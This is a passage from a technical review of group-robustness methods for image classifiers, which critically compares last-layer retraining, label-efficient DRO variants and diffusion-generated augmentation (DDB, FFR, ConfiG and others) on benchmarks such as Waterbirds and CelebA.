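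Group labels add 13 points over class balancing on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced by background, so a method that trains on it benefits from that balance without using group labels. Even ERM improves from 72.6% to 81.9% when it also trains on these images.

Practitioners will rarely have such a set, so LaBonte and colleagues also held out 5% of the training data, which has the usual skew, and retrained the last layer on it with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.4%, no better than ERM, although the best of four splits reached 77.4%. On CelebA it was 74.1%, 8 points above ERM. The held-out part of Waterbirds had only about 240 images, and its small size may explain some of the drop from 92.6%. Nguyen likewise learns the features on one part of the training data and refits the classifier on another. One version uses group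 labels for training, and another uses them only for validation.

SELF, short for selective last-layer finetuning, tries to find useful held-out images without group labels. Its best version works like this:

1. Train a network with ERM and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both on the held-out images and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Request class labels for the 20, 100 or 500 images on which they differ most.
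4. Fine-tune the last layer on these images, with the classes balanced.

LaBonte and colleagues use a simple model to show why disagreement might pick out minority images. Let c measure the bird and b the background, with positive values pointing to waterbird, and let each network's score be αc + βb. If α + β is the same for both networks, their scores differ by

|β₁ − β₂| · |c − b|

For a waterbird on water, c = 1 and b = 0.8, so the second factor is 0.2. On land, b = −0.8 and the factor is 1.8, so the networks disagree nine times as much. This ratio is the same whichever network relies more on the background.

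The selected images only partly fit this account. On Waterbirds, 67% of them come from minority groups, compared with 50% of the held-out set. On CelebA, the share of blond men rises only from 1% of the held-out set to 2% of the selected images, yet SELF reaches 83.9% worst-group accuracy. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen images instead reaches 91.1% on Waterbirds and 80.2 ± 6.4% on CelebA. Much of SELF's score therefore seems to come from a light, class-balanced adjustment of the last layer.

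SELF still needs group labels to choose its settings, but very few. LaBonte and colleagues found that it lost little accuracy with only 1% of them, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. On average, 99 CelebA validation images include one blond man, and accuracy measured on one image can only be 0% or 100%. That is hardly enough to rank the settings, so SELF's results probably don't vary much between them.

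### Estimated and partial labels

Another option is to label a few images and estimate the rest. SSA, short for Spread Spurious Attribute, uses a small labelled set to train a network that predicts the spurious attribute, then runs GroupDRO on the predicted groups. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the predicted probabilities instead of forcing each image into one group. In their method, PG-DRO, the loss of group g is

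L_g(θ) = Σ qᵢ_g · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ qᵢ_g

where qᵢ_g is the estimated probability that image i belongs to group g. A landbird on a muddy shore might count as 0.7 of a landbird on water and 0.3 of a landbird on land. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the methods have all, a tenth or a twentieth of the validation labels:

| Dataset and share of validation labels | PG-DRO | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
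| Waterbirds, all | 91.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, a tenth | 90.3% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, a twentieth | 89.2% | 87.1% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, all | 90.0% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, a tenth | 90.6% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, a twentieth | 89.4% | 86.7% | 82.2% |

A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is 60 images, which can be enough because the predictor only has to recognise the background. The class label gives the other half of the group. Similarly, a random twentieth of the CelebA validation set includes only about nine blond men, but a network can learn gender from all of the more than 400 men in it. Ghosal and Li point out that PG-DRO's 89.4% beats the 88.7% that GroupDRO got with group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference is about one photograph of a blond man, so it's safer to call this a tie, which is still impressive with so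 few group labels.

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, object to guessing when the attribute is sensitive. A predicted gender may be wrong, and a correct one may reveal what a person chose to withhold. Their method, Worst-off DRO, never settles on one guess. It considers every assignment of the missing labels that fits the known labels and the groups' approximate shares of the data, and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

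minimise over θ: max over assignments a, max over g of L_g(θ; a)

If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is an upper bound on the GroupDRO loss with full labels, which is the loss that matters. The method's weakness is that it relies on the groups' shares of the data. If these are unknown, they must be estimated from the labelled images, assuming that labels are missing at random. With 480 labelled images from Waterbirds, the estimated share of waterbirds on land has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, when the true share is 1.2%. Relative to group size, the error is largest for the smallest group, where an accurate estimate matters most.

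Generated images can also help with labelling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, 2024) collect images of a suspected spurious concept from outside the dataset, some of them AI-generated, and use them to estimate group labels for robust training. They report improvements of up to 33.1% over baselines. Their method needs no labels for the spurious attribute, but someone still has to choose the concept.

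### How group knowledge reaches a generator

Image generation also gets most of its group knowledge from naming the concept. The prompt "a landbird on a lake" requires no labelled photographs, but its author has already identified the spurious attribute and the combination on which the classifier fails. On Waterbirds, this is much of the information that the labels would provide. FFR, which trains on balanced generated images before real ones, depends on the same knowledge, because balancing an attribute requires identifying it first.

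Other methods use the group labels themselves. Clustered DreamBooth divides each known group into clusters and fine-tunes a generator on each cluster. Techniques such as DreamBooth and textual inversion can adapt a generator to a subject from a handful of images. A researcher could use validation labels to pick 20 to 40 minority images for this purpose and still accurately report that the method uses no group labels in training. But with only 23 images of blond men, last-layer retraining (DFR) achieved three quarters of its gain on CelebA, so the proper baseline is DFR with the same 20 to 40 images.

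Group labels can also enter a method less visibly, when researchers choose how many images to generate, how strongly to edit them and which ones to discard. If they base these choices on worst-group validation accuracy, the method has used group labels from the validation set, the kind of label that raised JTT's worst-group accuracy by 40 points.

ASPIRE's results can depend heavily on whether the training that follows uses group labels. ASPIRE itself uses a language model and an image editor to find spurious features without group labels, then generates images without those features. In the figures that Luo and colleagues collected, ASPIRE followed by ERM gets 78.7% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA. Followed by DFR, which uses group labels to refit the last layer, it gets 85.3% and 85.5%. The 35-point gain on CelebA comes from that refitting. DFR without generated images gets 92.9% and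 88.3% in the same paper, so there is no sign that ASPIRE's images add anything once the labels are available. However, the collected figures come from different papers, and the networks may differ in other ways.

SAGE comes closest to using no group information. It clusters the training images by their features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and generates more images for small clusters. Some of its settings could still reflect group information. Luo and colleagues merge similar clusters at a threshold multiplier of 2.5 on Waterbirds and 4.0 on the other two datasets, and they take the classifier's training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had group-labelled validation data. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose these settings without a worst-group score to guide them.

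The methods compared with SAGE have an advantage on the shelf version of MetaShift, where every validation image shows a cat or dog on a shelf, the same context as in the test set. Methods that choose settings on those images use information about the test context that SAGE lacks, and DFR also fits its last layer on them.

### The pretrained generator

All these methods also use knowledge from outside the dataset. The standard classifier starts from weights trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. SAGE's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on a far larger collection of captioned web images. It can produce a gull in a forest partly because that collection has so many gulls and forests, while GroupDRO has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

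Using the outside knowledge in a pretrained image generator is arguably fair. Anyone can download these generators, and a hospital or conservation group that wants an accurate classifier has no reason to avoid them. The baselines rely on outside data too, since GroupDRO normally starts from pretrained weights. Generated images can also improve a network small enough to run on a phone, where a large pretrained model might be too slow.

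One objection to such a comparison is that it mixes the effect of generating images with the effect of having more outside data. SAGE already runs CLIP on every training image, so CLIP could also supply the classifier's features, with a last layer refitted on balanced real images. If that scored as high as SAGE, there would be little reason to generate images unless the final classifier had to be small.

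Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A practitioner cares about the final accuracy. Someone who wants to know what generation adds needs four measurements, all with the same group labels:

| Classifier's starting weights | No generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | A | B |
| Web-scale image-text model | C | D |

Papers on generated images usually report B − A, if the baseline is good enough to count as A. D − C is the gain that remains when the classifier is given comparable outside information. If B − A is large and D − C is close to zero, the generator has mainly passed the benefits of web-scale pretraining to a smaller network.

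C would have to be a carefully trained baseline, because a stronger backbone does not remove spurious correlations by itself. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang (2022) trained small add-on modules for large pretrained models and left the models unchanged. This raised accuracy by up to 56.0 points over zero-shot use, in which the model classifies without training on the task. Comparing a generated-image method with zero-shot CLIP would therefore be as misleading as comparing it with untuned ERM.

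*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) still treats spurious correlations as an open problem for image-text models. Its method fine-tunes a small share of the parameters without group labels and, like JTT and LfF, uses a biased model's failures to identify minority images. It would be a natural choice for C when a generative method claims to need no group labels. If the generative method uses validation labels, a last layer fitted on group-balanced real images would suit C.

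Luo and colleagues' 2026 experiments are all in the top row. They use CLIP to cluster the images, but their classifier is always an ImageNet ResNet-50, so their results can't separate what generation adds from what web-scale pretraining would have added anyway. The web-scale collection may include some of the test photographs, so experiments in the bottom row would need a check for overlap. The generator's training data could include them too, so B and D would also need that data checked.

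## Adding generated images to the real training set

The most direct way to use a generator is to make images of the rare groups, mix them with the real training images and train on everything. *SYNAuG* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2023) did this with little more than text prompts. For Waterbirds, they gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "The photo of water bird in land" and used the generated images to balance the training set. They trained the network with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and then refitted the last layer on balanced real images.

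The generator is old by now, but the experiment has a useful design. Moon and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with and without generated images, and with and without the refitted last layer, over five runs:

| Training images | Last layer as trained | Last layer refitted on balanced real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 73.7 ± 3.0% | 91.2 ± 1.9% |
| Real and generated | 79.9 ± 2.2% | 92.9 ± 0.5% |

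Generated images add 6.2 points of worst-group accuracy to plain training, but only 1.7 points, or about 11 of 642 waterbirds, once the last layer is refitted (DFR). Refitting without generated images adds 17.5 points and reaches 91.2%. That figure comes from a rerun of DFR by Moon and colleagues. The score usually quoted for DFR is 92.9%, the same as they get with generated images. They reach 93.2% by adjusting the trained last layer instead of fitting a new one.

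Even the 1.7 points may not all come from generation, since SYNAuG also uses Mixup. On a 100-class dataset where some classes have very few images, Moon and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Plain training got 38.0%, generated images raised this to 52.4%, more varied prompts to 53.5%, Mixup to 55.5% and last-layer fine-tuning to 58.6%. Photographs collected from the web got 54.1%, slightly more than generated images got without Mixup and fine-tuning. Moon and colleagues conclude that generated images work much better than web photographs, but they don't state whether they used Mixup or fine-tuning with the web photographs.

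In one experiment, a simple classifier could tell real images from generated ones 74% of the time. If most waterbirds on land in a training set are generated, a model can learn to use traces of the generator as a new shortcut. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) reports that mixing real and generated images works less well than training on them in sequence.

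### Diffusion Driven Balancing

An image made from a prompt can differ from the dataset in framing, lighting and style as well as in the group it shows. Diffusion Driven Balancing, or DDB, avoids some of this by editing real training images. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, presented it at the ICCV conference in 2025. It turns a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest:

1. Train a network with ERM and select the images in each class with the lowest loss. Most of them belong to majority groups.
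2. Teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each class from 20 to 40 example images.
3. Find the bird in each selected image with LangSAM, a model that outlines whatever object a text prompt names.
4. Repaint the outlined area as the other class.
5. Discard the edits that seem to have failed.
6. Continue training the ERM network on the real and generated images, with extra weight on the generated ones.

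Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and it makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. Step 2 uses textual inversion, which leaves the image model unchanged and looks for the word embedding C that best helps it predict the noise in the example images:

minimise over C: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, prompt containing C)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy image in the model's compressed representation, and ε_θ is the model's prediction at noise level t. The prompt has the form "A photo of a C bird".

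Step 4 adds noise only inside the outline. If M is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and z₀ is the original image, the noisy version is

z_t = (1 − M) · z₀ + M · (√ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε)

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The background stays as it was, and the model fills in a new bird guided by the learned word.

The word is supposed to capture only the class, but its examples come from minority groups. The supplement to *DDB* explains this choice using CelebA, where the outline is meant to contain only the hair but often includes the face, so Stable Diffusion repaints the face too. If the word for "not blond" is learned from pictures of non-blond women, it also carries information about the group, and the new face is a non-blond woman's, which is the kind of image the method needs. The examples are either validation images with group labels or training images with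 a high loss.

### Which edits survive

DDB applies two tests to each edited image. An image passes the first if the ERM network gives the old class a lower probability than it does on average for real training images of that class. This test is lenient if the network fits its training data well, because the average is then close to 1.

The second test uses integrated gradients, a way of dividing a change in a network's output among the pixels that caused it. For an original image x, an edited image x′ and the network's score f for the new class, pixel k contributes

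IG_k = (x′_k − x_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x + α(x′ − x))/∂x_k dα

DDB adds up the contributions inside the outline and keeps the image if the sum exceeds a threshold. The contributions across the whole image add up to the total rise in the network's score for the new class, so the sum inside the outline measures how much of that rise came from the new bird itself.

The following counts leave out CelebA, and the last column subtracts the discarded edits:

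| Original images | Edited | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 1,300 | 531 | 769 new waterbirds |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 1,112 | 393 | 719 new landbirds |
| MetaShift, cats | 400 | 134 | 266 new dogs |
| MetaShift, dogs | 400 | 299 | 101 new cats |

Three quarters of the dog edits fail, mostly because the dog is too small or isn't in the picture. On CelebA, some edits fail because the person is bald or wearing a hat. Yazdan Parast and colleagues list 120,000 edited CelebA images of non-blond people and say they discarded 7,439. The 120,000 must be 12,000, since their class-balanced training set has only 24,267 non-blond people, which means they discarded 62%.

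Low loss also does not reliably identify the majority group on CelebA. The 12,000 images include 5,125 women, because non-blond men and women are about equally common. Giving these women blond hair only adds to the largest group. Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that group labels help with it.

A more general drawback of using a biased network to filter the edits is that it can discard useful images. If Stable Diffusion generates a good image of a gull in a forest, but the ERM network still confidently classifies it as a landbird because of the trees, the first test discards it, even though the network needs to learn from such images. The pruning still helps on balance. Without it, worst-group accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA, and from 81.2% to 80.6% on MetaShift, where the difference amounts to about one cat image.

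### How heavily the generated images count

The final training step minimises

L_total = L_train + γ₁ · L_gen1 + γ₂ · L_gen2

where L_train is the ordinary loss and the other two terms are the average losses on the generated images of each class. Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose γ₁ and γ₂ from the whole numbers 1 to 10 by worst-group validation accuracy:

| Dataset | γ₁ | γ₂ | Share of the total weight in the generated terms |
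|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6 | 10 | 16/17, or 94% |
| CelebA | 2 | 7 | 9/10, or 90% |
| MetaShift | 1 | 4 | 5/6, or 83% |

The weight of 10 multiplies an average over only a few generated images. A mini-batch of 32 on Waterbirds contains roughly 24 real images, plus four generated ones for each class. Each generated image therefore counts somewhere between 50 and 90 times as much as a real one, compared with a 62-fold difference in ordinary group reweighting. The real images get only about one seventeenth of the total weight, and nearly all of that goes to the majority groups. Ten was also the largest weight tried, so a larger one might have scored higher.

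DDB therefore tests generation and extreme reweighting together, and none of its ablations separates them. Yazdan Parast and colleagues vary the pruning, the number of generated images and the number of examples for the learned word, but they always train on upweighted generated images and never give the same weight to the real minority images alone.

That experiment would be easy to run. It would start from the same ERM network, replace the two generated terms with average losses on the 184 real landbirds on water and the 56 real waterbirds on land, and search over the same weights. The network would probably overfit badly to the 56 images if they were weighted so heavily, which would be good evidence that the variety of the generated birds matters. But with a lower weight or earlier stopping, it might do nearly as well as DDB, and the published scores don't show whether it would.

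One additional experiment uses weights of 1, though the generated terms still make up two thirds of the total. DDB raised average accuracy from 43.3% to 62.6% on cockroaches and bees from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for standard classifiers. The optimiser and learning rate also changed between the two stages, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of generation either.

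*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that adding images from a personalised generator outperforms both changing the training objective on the original data and generating images in other ways. The paper tunes every classifier's learning rate and weight decay on validation data, which at least removes one common reason for a weak baseline.

### DDB against DFR

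Here are the main DDB results, with baseline scores taken from earlier papers:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | DDB | DDB minus DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 92.9 ± 0.2% | 93.0 ± 0.1% | +0.1 |
| CelebA | 42.2% | 88.3 ± 1.1% | 85.8 ± 1.4% | −2.5 |
| MetaShift, shelf version | 67.0% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 81.2 ± 0.2% | +8.4 |

On Waterbirds, DDB and DFR differ by less than one test image. On CelebA, DDB misclassifies four or five more of the 180 blond men than DFR does. Its average accuracy on CelebA is also lower, at 87.3% compared with 91.3% for DFR and 96.0% for ERM.

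DDB's clear win is on MetaShift, where its margin is equivalent to about 17 cat photographs. DFR has only 81 photographs with shelves for refitting its last layer, but DDB neither trains on nor generates any images with shelves. It generates images of cats on benches and dogs on beds, which apparently makes the network rely less on surroundings in general. A generator may not be essential for this, because Decompose-and-Compose gets 78.3% worst-group accuracy by recombining parts of real images.

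The Waterbirds score also depends on the examples used to learn the new word:

| Example images | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits discarded | 1,018 | 818 | 804 | 737 | 782 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |

Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that textual inversion helps, and that better words lead to fewer discarded images. Both conclusions seem plausible, but there is no good reason for 30 examples to do about three points better than either 20 or 40. More likely, the result depends on which word the optimisation happens to find. If the four learned words are treated as four draws from the same procedure, they average 90.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

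The headline result of 93.0 ± 0.1% is the best of these four. The ± 0.1 covers only the variation across three repetitions of the final training step, not the variation from learning the word and generating the images. Someone who runs the whole procedure once on Waterbirds should perhaps expect about 91%, which is lower than DFR's accuracy.

Adding more generated images does not reliably raise worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the paper adds 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 generated images of blond men and either 1,000 or 2,000 of non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy across the six combinations ranges from 85.6% to 87.1%, a difference of about three test photographs, and is highest with 2,000 images of each group.

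In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) list DDB at 88.4 ± 1.8% on Waterbirds and 78.2 ± 2.2% on MetaShift, 4.6 and 3.0 points below the original scores. They do not say whether they reran the method, but they probably did, because their table also has a DDB score on a fox-and-wolf task that they put together themselves, and the original paper has no such experiment. The larger ± values would also make sense if each run included new generated images.

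If Yadav and colleagues reran the method, the drop could come from poorly chosen settings or from the method being fragile. It is impossible to tell which without the loss weights, thresholds and example images they used. Their figure is close to the 88.9% that DDB got without a learned word.

### Changing the background instead of the bird

Yadav and colleagues take the opposite approach to DDB, keeping the bird and replacing its background. They find the bird with Grounding DINO, which locates objects named in text, and outline it with the segmentation model SAM. The diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill then generates four new backgrounds around it, which for Waterbirds are an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest floor. They then paste the original bird back in with softened edges, so the class label should remain correct.

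Every training bird therefore appears on two kinds of land and two kinds of water. This should increase the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 2,282, since all 1,113 waterbirds get two new land backgrounds each. However, the paper's table of image counts lists only 280, five times the original 56. According to the text, each new image belongs to the group that matches its new background, but the counts make sense only if it stays in the group of its source image. The group assignment matters because the last stage of the method uses GroupDRO, which relies on group labels.

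Before that stage comes contrastive training, which does not use class labels. The network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the loss rewards it for giving similar lists to two versions of the same bird on different backgrounds. For an image m with partner p, it is

loss_m = −log( exp(sim(m, p)/τ) / Σ over n ≠ m of exp(sim(m, n)/τ) )

where sim is the cosine similarity between two lists and τ is 0.2. The sum covers every other image in the mini-batch, including the partner.

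Suppose a mini-batch has two versions each of a gull and a woodpecker, with one version of each bird in the forest. A network that relies on the birds might give the two gulls a similarity of 0.8 and any gull and woodpecker 0.3. The loss for the gull in the forest is then 0.15. A network that relies on backgrounds might give the two gulls 0.2, the gull and woodpecker in the forest 0.9, and the forest gull and the other woodpecker 0.2, which raises the loss to 3.6. The generated images thus add information missing from ordinary labels, namely that two pictures show the same bird.

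The pairing is imperfect. If the method draws two of the four backgrounds at random, a third of the pairs will combine ocean with lake or mountain with forest. A network could match those pairs by recognising water or land.

After ten epochs of contrastive training, Yadav and colleagues fine-tune the network for two epochs with equal group weights and four with GroupDRO. The earlier layers get a lower learning rate than the last one, to protect what they have learned. This requires group labels for training as well as validation. The worst-group accuracies were:

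| Dataset | GroupDRO | DFR | Background randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.6 ± 1.3% | 92.3 ± 0.4% | 92.5 ± 0.3% |
| MetaShift, shelf version | 67.1 ± 3.5% | 72.8 ± 0.6% | 81.7 ± 2.2% |
| NICO++, foxes and wolves | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 87.3 ± 3.9% | 87.4 ± 3.8% |

As with DDB, the method ties with DFR on Waterbirds and gains about nine points on MetaShift's shelf images. Its MetaShift score is half a point above the original DDB score, a difference of one cat image, although one method repaints the animal and the other repaints everything else.

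The NICO++ subset again has test contexts that are missing from training: autumn scenes and dim light. DFR does as well as the generated images. The smallest test group has 113 foxes, so the 0.1-point difference between the two methods is much smaller than the change from classifying one more photograph correctly.

Yadav and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on Waterbirds:

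| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% |
| No contrastive training | 89.6% |
| No epochs with equal group weights | 87.7% |
| Same learning rate for all layers | 85.8% |

Without contrastive training, the network trains directly on the generated images with GroupDRO and gets 89.6%, two points below the 91.6% quoted for GroupDRO on real images only. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adding thousands of generated images made GroupDRO worse.

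The comparison is weak evidence at best. The 89.6% comes from a schedule designed for contrastive training, with low learning rates meant to protect features that this version never learned. GroupDRO's 91.6% has no stated settings and may come from an earlier paper with its own tuning. 89.6% would be an improvement over the 85.7% from the SpuCo benchmark. The two-point gap between 89.6% and 91.6% is only 13 waterbirds, and each score has a test-set standard error of more than one point.

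Yadav and colleagues don't include a control that trains on the real images alone with the same six epochs, warm-up and learning rates, so their ablation can't show that the generated data contributed anything. They interpret their 89.6% as confirmation that adding generated data is not enough without contrastive training. The two fine-tuning choices each make a bigger difference than the contrastive stage, so an ordinary GroupDRO run might also gain from them.

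### Images on which a teacher and a student disagree

DDB discards an edited image if the biased network still strongly favours the old class. Such images could be kept if a second, more reliable network confirmed that they show the new class. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, use a second network this way for knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the output probabilities of a large teacher. Their method, ConfiG, also searches for images that the student gets wrong and the teacher gets right.

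They test it in a harder setting than usual, with the minority groups entirely missing from the training data. The CelebA-HQ task is to tell men from women, with 250 training images of young blond women and 250 of older men who are not blond. The test set has all eight combinations of gender, age and hair colour. SpuCo Birds has 250 waterbirds on water and 250 landbirds on land. Both datasets differ from the CelebA and Waterbirds tasks above, so the scores aren't comparable.

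The student is a vision transformer with 5.8 million parameters, and the teacher is a large CLIP model. After training on the real images, the student disagreed with the teacher on 2,351 CelebA-HQ test images, and 96% of these belonged to groups missing from training. On SpuCo Birds, the share was 94%. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that an image belongs to a missing group, and it can be found without group labels.

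ConfiG first edits each training image into the other class with Stable Diffusion. It then adjusts the inputs to the generator to minimise

s² + (1 − t)²

where s and t are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the new class. If an edited picture of a young blond man gets 0.9 from both, the loss is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the student's probability drops to 0.1 while the teacher's stays at 0.9, it is 0.02. The search stops below 0.05 or after ten steps. A new student then trains on a mixture in which each real image has a 50% chance of being replaced by a generated one.

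The table shows worst-group accuracy over six training runs:

| Added to the real images | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.4 ± 8.1% | 13.0 ± 6.7% |
| Search for disagreement only | 71.1 ± 3.7% | 21.6 ± 3.6% |
| Edit into the other class only | 87.0 ± 1.6% | 33.2 ± 3.4% |
| Both (ConfiG) | 88.2 ± 2.1% | 39.5 ± 4.5% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 91.9% | 93.8% |

On CelebA-HQ, nearly all the gain comes from the edit. This is probably because turning a young blond woman in an image into a man, while changing little else, directly produces an example of a missing group, much as DDB does. The search adds about one point on CelebA-HQ and six on SpuCo Birds.

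The baseline is weak, though, because the only ordinary augmentation by default is a slight random crop. With stronger crops, flips and Mixup, the student gets 74.4% on CelebA-HQ and 37.2% on SpuCo Birds without generated images. ConfiG with the same augmentation gets 90.0% and 51.6%, so its advantage shrinks from 34.7 to 15.6 points on the first dataset and from 26.5 to 14.4 on the second. These are still large gains, and this time reweighting can't explain them because there are no real minority images to reweight. Plain ERM and two methods for reducing bias without group labels all scored between 45% and 58% on CelebA-HQ before Popp and colleagues added generated images.

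The teacher's knowledge is a more likely alternative explanation. The teacher has a worst-group accuracy above 90% on both tasks without any training on them, so the generated images are useful mainly when the final network has to be small. With a weaker teacher that gets 75.7% on CelebA-HQ, the student improves from 38.4% to 67.7%. A good teacher also takes some care to set up. On SpuCo Birds, CLIP does badly with the class names "waterbird" and "landbird", presumably because they mention the background, so Popp and colleagues had it choose among individual species.

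In a further experiment, Popp and colleagues included real minority images. They tripled the SpuCo Birds training set to 750 images per class, 10% of which break the usual link with the background. The student gets 40.0% from real images alone, 27 points more than with the smaller set and about the same gain as ConfiG brought to that set. Adding ConfiG images to the larger set raises the score to 59.5%, and Diff-Mix, a simpler method that also edits images into other classes, gets 57.6%.

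Generated images still add nearly 20 points over a student that weights all real images equally, even when each class has 75 real minority images. Popp and colleagues left out GroupDRO because their method is designed for settings without group labels. But 75 minority images per class is more than DFR gets from half of the Waterbirds validation set, and the paper reports no result for simply balancing them.

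## Training on balanced generated images before real ones

When most of the images of waterbirds on land are generated, a network trained on real and generated images together could learn to classify birds on land by whether the image is generated. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) proposed *From Fake to Real* (FFR) to prevent this. FFR first trains a network on generated images alone, with the same number from every group, and then fine-tunes it on the real images.

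### How a mixture creates a new shortcut

Qraitem and colleagues compare FFR with two ways of mixing. Uniform balancing generates just enough images to make all groups the same size. Additive balancing leaves the real dataset as it is and adds a generated one with equal groups. On Waterbirds, uniform balancing would bring every group up to 3,498 images:

| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds | More common class |
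|---|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 3,498 | 56 | landbird, 98% |
| Land, generated | 0 | 3,442 | waterbird, 100% |
| Water, real | 184 | 1,057 | waterbird, 85% |
| Water, generated | 3,314 | 2,441 | landbird, 58% |

Each background has the same number of landbirds and waterbirds, so the background alone no longer predicts the class. But a rule that used only the background and whether the image is real or generated could label 81% of the 13,992 images correctly. On test images, which are all real, the rule is the same as the old shortcut of labeling birds on land as landbirds and birds on water as waterbirds.

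Qraitem and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Y be the class, B the spurious attribute and G the source of an image, real or generated. If Y depends on B in the real data, then no way of adding generated images can make P(Y | B, G) equal to P(Y) throughout. They prove it by counting images, but it follows almost at once. Adding generated images doesn't change the real ones, so

P(Y | B, G = real) in the mixture = P(Y | B) in the original data

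and the right-hand side varies with B by assumption.

The theorem is correct but weak. It amounts to the fact that the real part of the mixture keeps its bias, which is no reason to expect a network to use the source as a clue. FFR's second stage has the same bias because it trains only on the same real images, and Qraitem and colleagues accept that the network may relearn the bias there. The theorem also covers only adding images, not weighting them. With additive balancing, giving equal weight to every combination of class, background and source would make the class independent of background and source.

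The case for two stages therefore depends on how training proceeds. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image pushes the network's score toward the correct class with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If the first stage leaves the network at p = 0.95 for a real waterbird on water, 1 − p is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a network that starts undecided. The image then pushes the pretrained network a tenth as strongly to use the water as an extra clue.

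### FFR's gain over each baseline

Qraitem and colleagues crossed four uses of generated images (none, uniform balancing, additive balancing and FFR) with four training methods (ERM, resampling, GroupDRO and DFR). They trained ResNet-50 networks on three datasets:

- CelebA-HQ, where the task is to say whether a person is smiling and gender is the spurious attribute.
- UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, where the task is to recognise gender and age is the spurious attribute.
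- SpuCo Animals, with small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds. The spurious attribute is indoors or outdoors for the dogs and land or water for the birds.

Qraitem and colleagues discarded minority images until the bias ratio reached 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9%. A later version of their paper, presented at the ECCV conference in 2024, adds a 90% ratio for the two face datasets. They generated images with Stable Diffusion, using prompts that named the class and the spurious attribute.

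Worst-group accuracy at a bias ratio of 99.9% was:

| Training method | Generated images | UTKFace | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 5.9% | 37.6% | 3.7% |
| ERM | Uniform | 33.0% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| ERM | Additive | 23.2% | 57.3% | 39.9% |
| ERM | FFR | 42.9% | 77.1% | 74.9% |
| Resampling | None | 29.9% | 44.4% | 44.0% |
| Resampling | Uniform | 31.2% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
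| Resampling | Additive | 31.1% | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| Resampling | FFR | 49.3% | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| GroupDRO | None | 23.3% | 55.2% | 8.4% |
| GroupDRO | Uniform | 34.6% | 66.2% | 48.5% |
| GroupDRO | Additive | 42.3% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| GroupDRO | FFR | 47.2% | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| DFR | None | 35.2% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| DFR | Uniform | 45.8% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| DFR | Additive | 46.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
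| DFR | FFR | 55.3% | 85.1% | 75.4% |

Subtracting the "None" row from the FFR row gives FFR's gain over each training method, in percentage points:

| Training method | UTKFace | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.0 | 39.5 | 71.2 |
| Resampling | 19.4 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| GroupDRO | 23.9 | 28.1 | 66.7 |
| DFR | 20.1 | 27.5 | 21.7 |

DFR is the best method without generated images on all three datasets, and the best FFR combination beats it by 20 to 29 points in worst-group accuracy. On SpuCo Animals, the gain is 22 points over DFR, compared with 71 over ERM. The gains over DFR are far larger than the gain from adding generated images to DFR on the standard version of Waterbirds.

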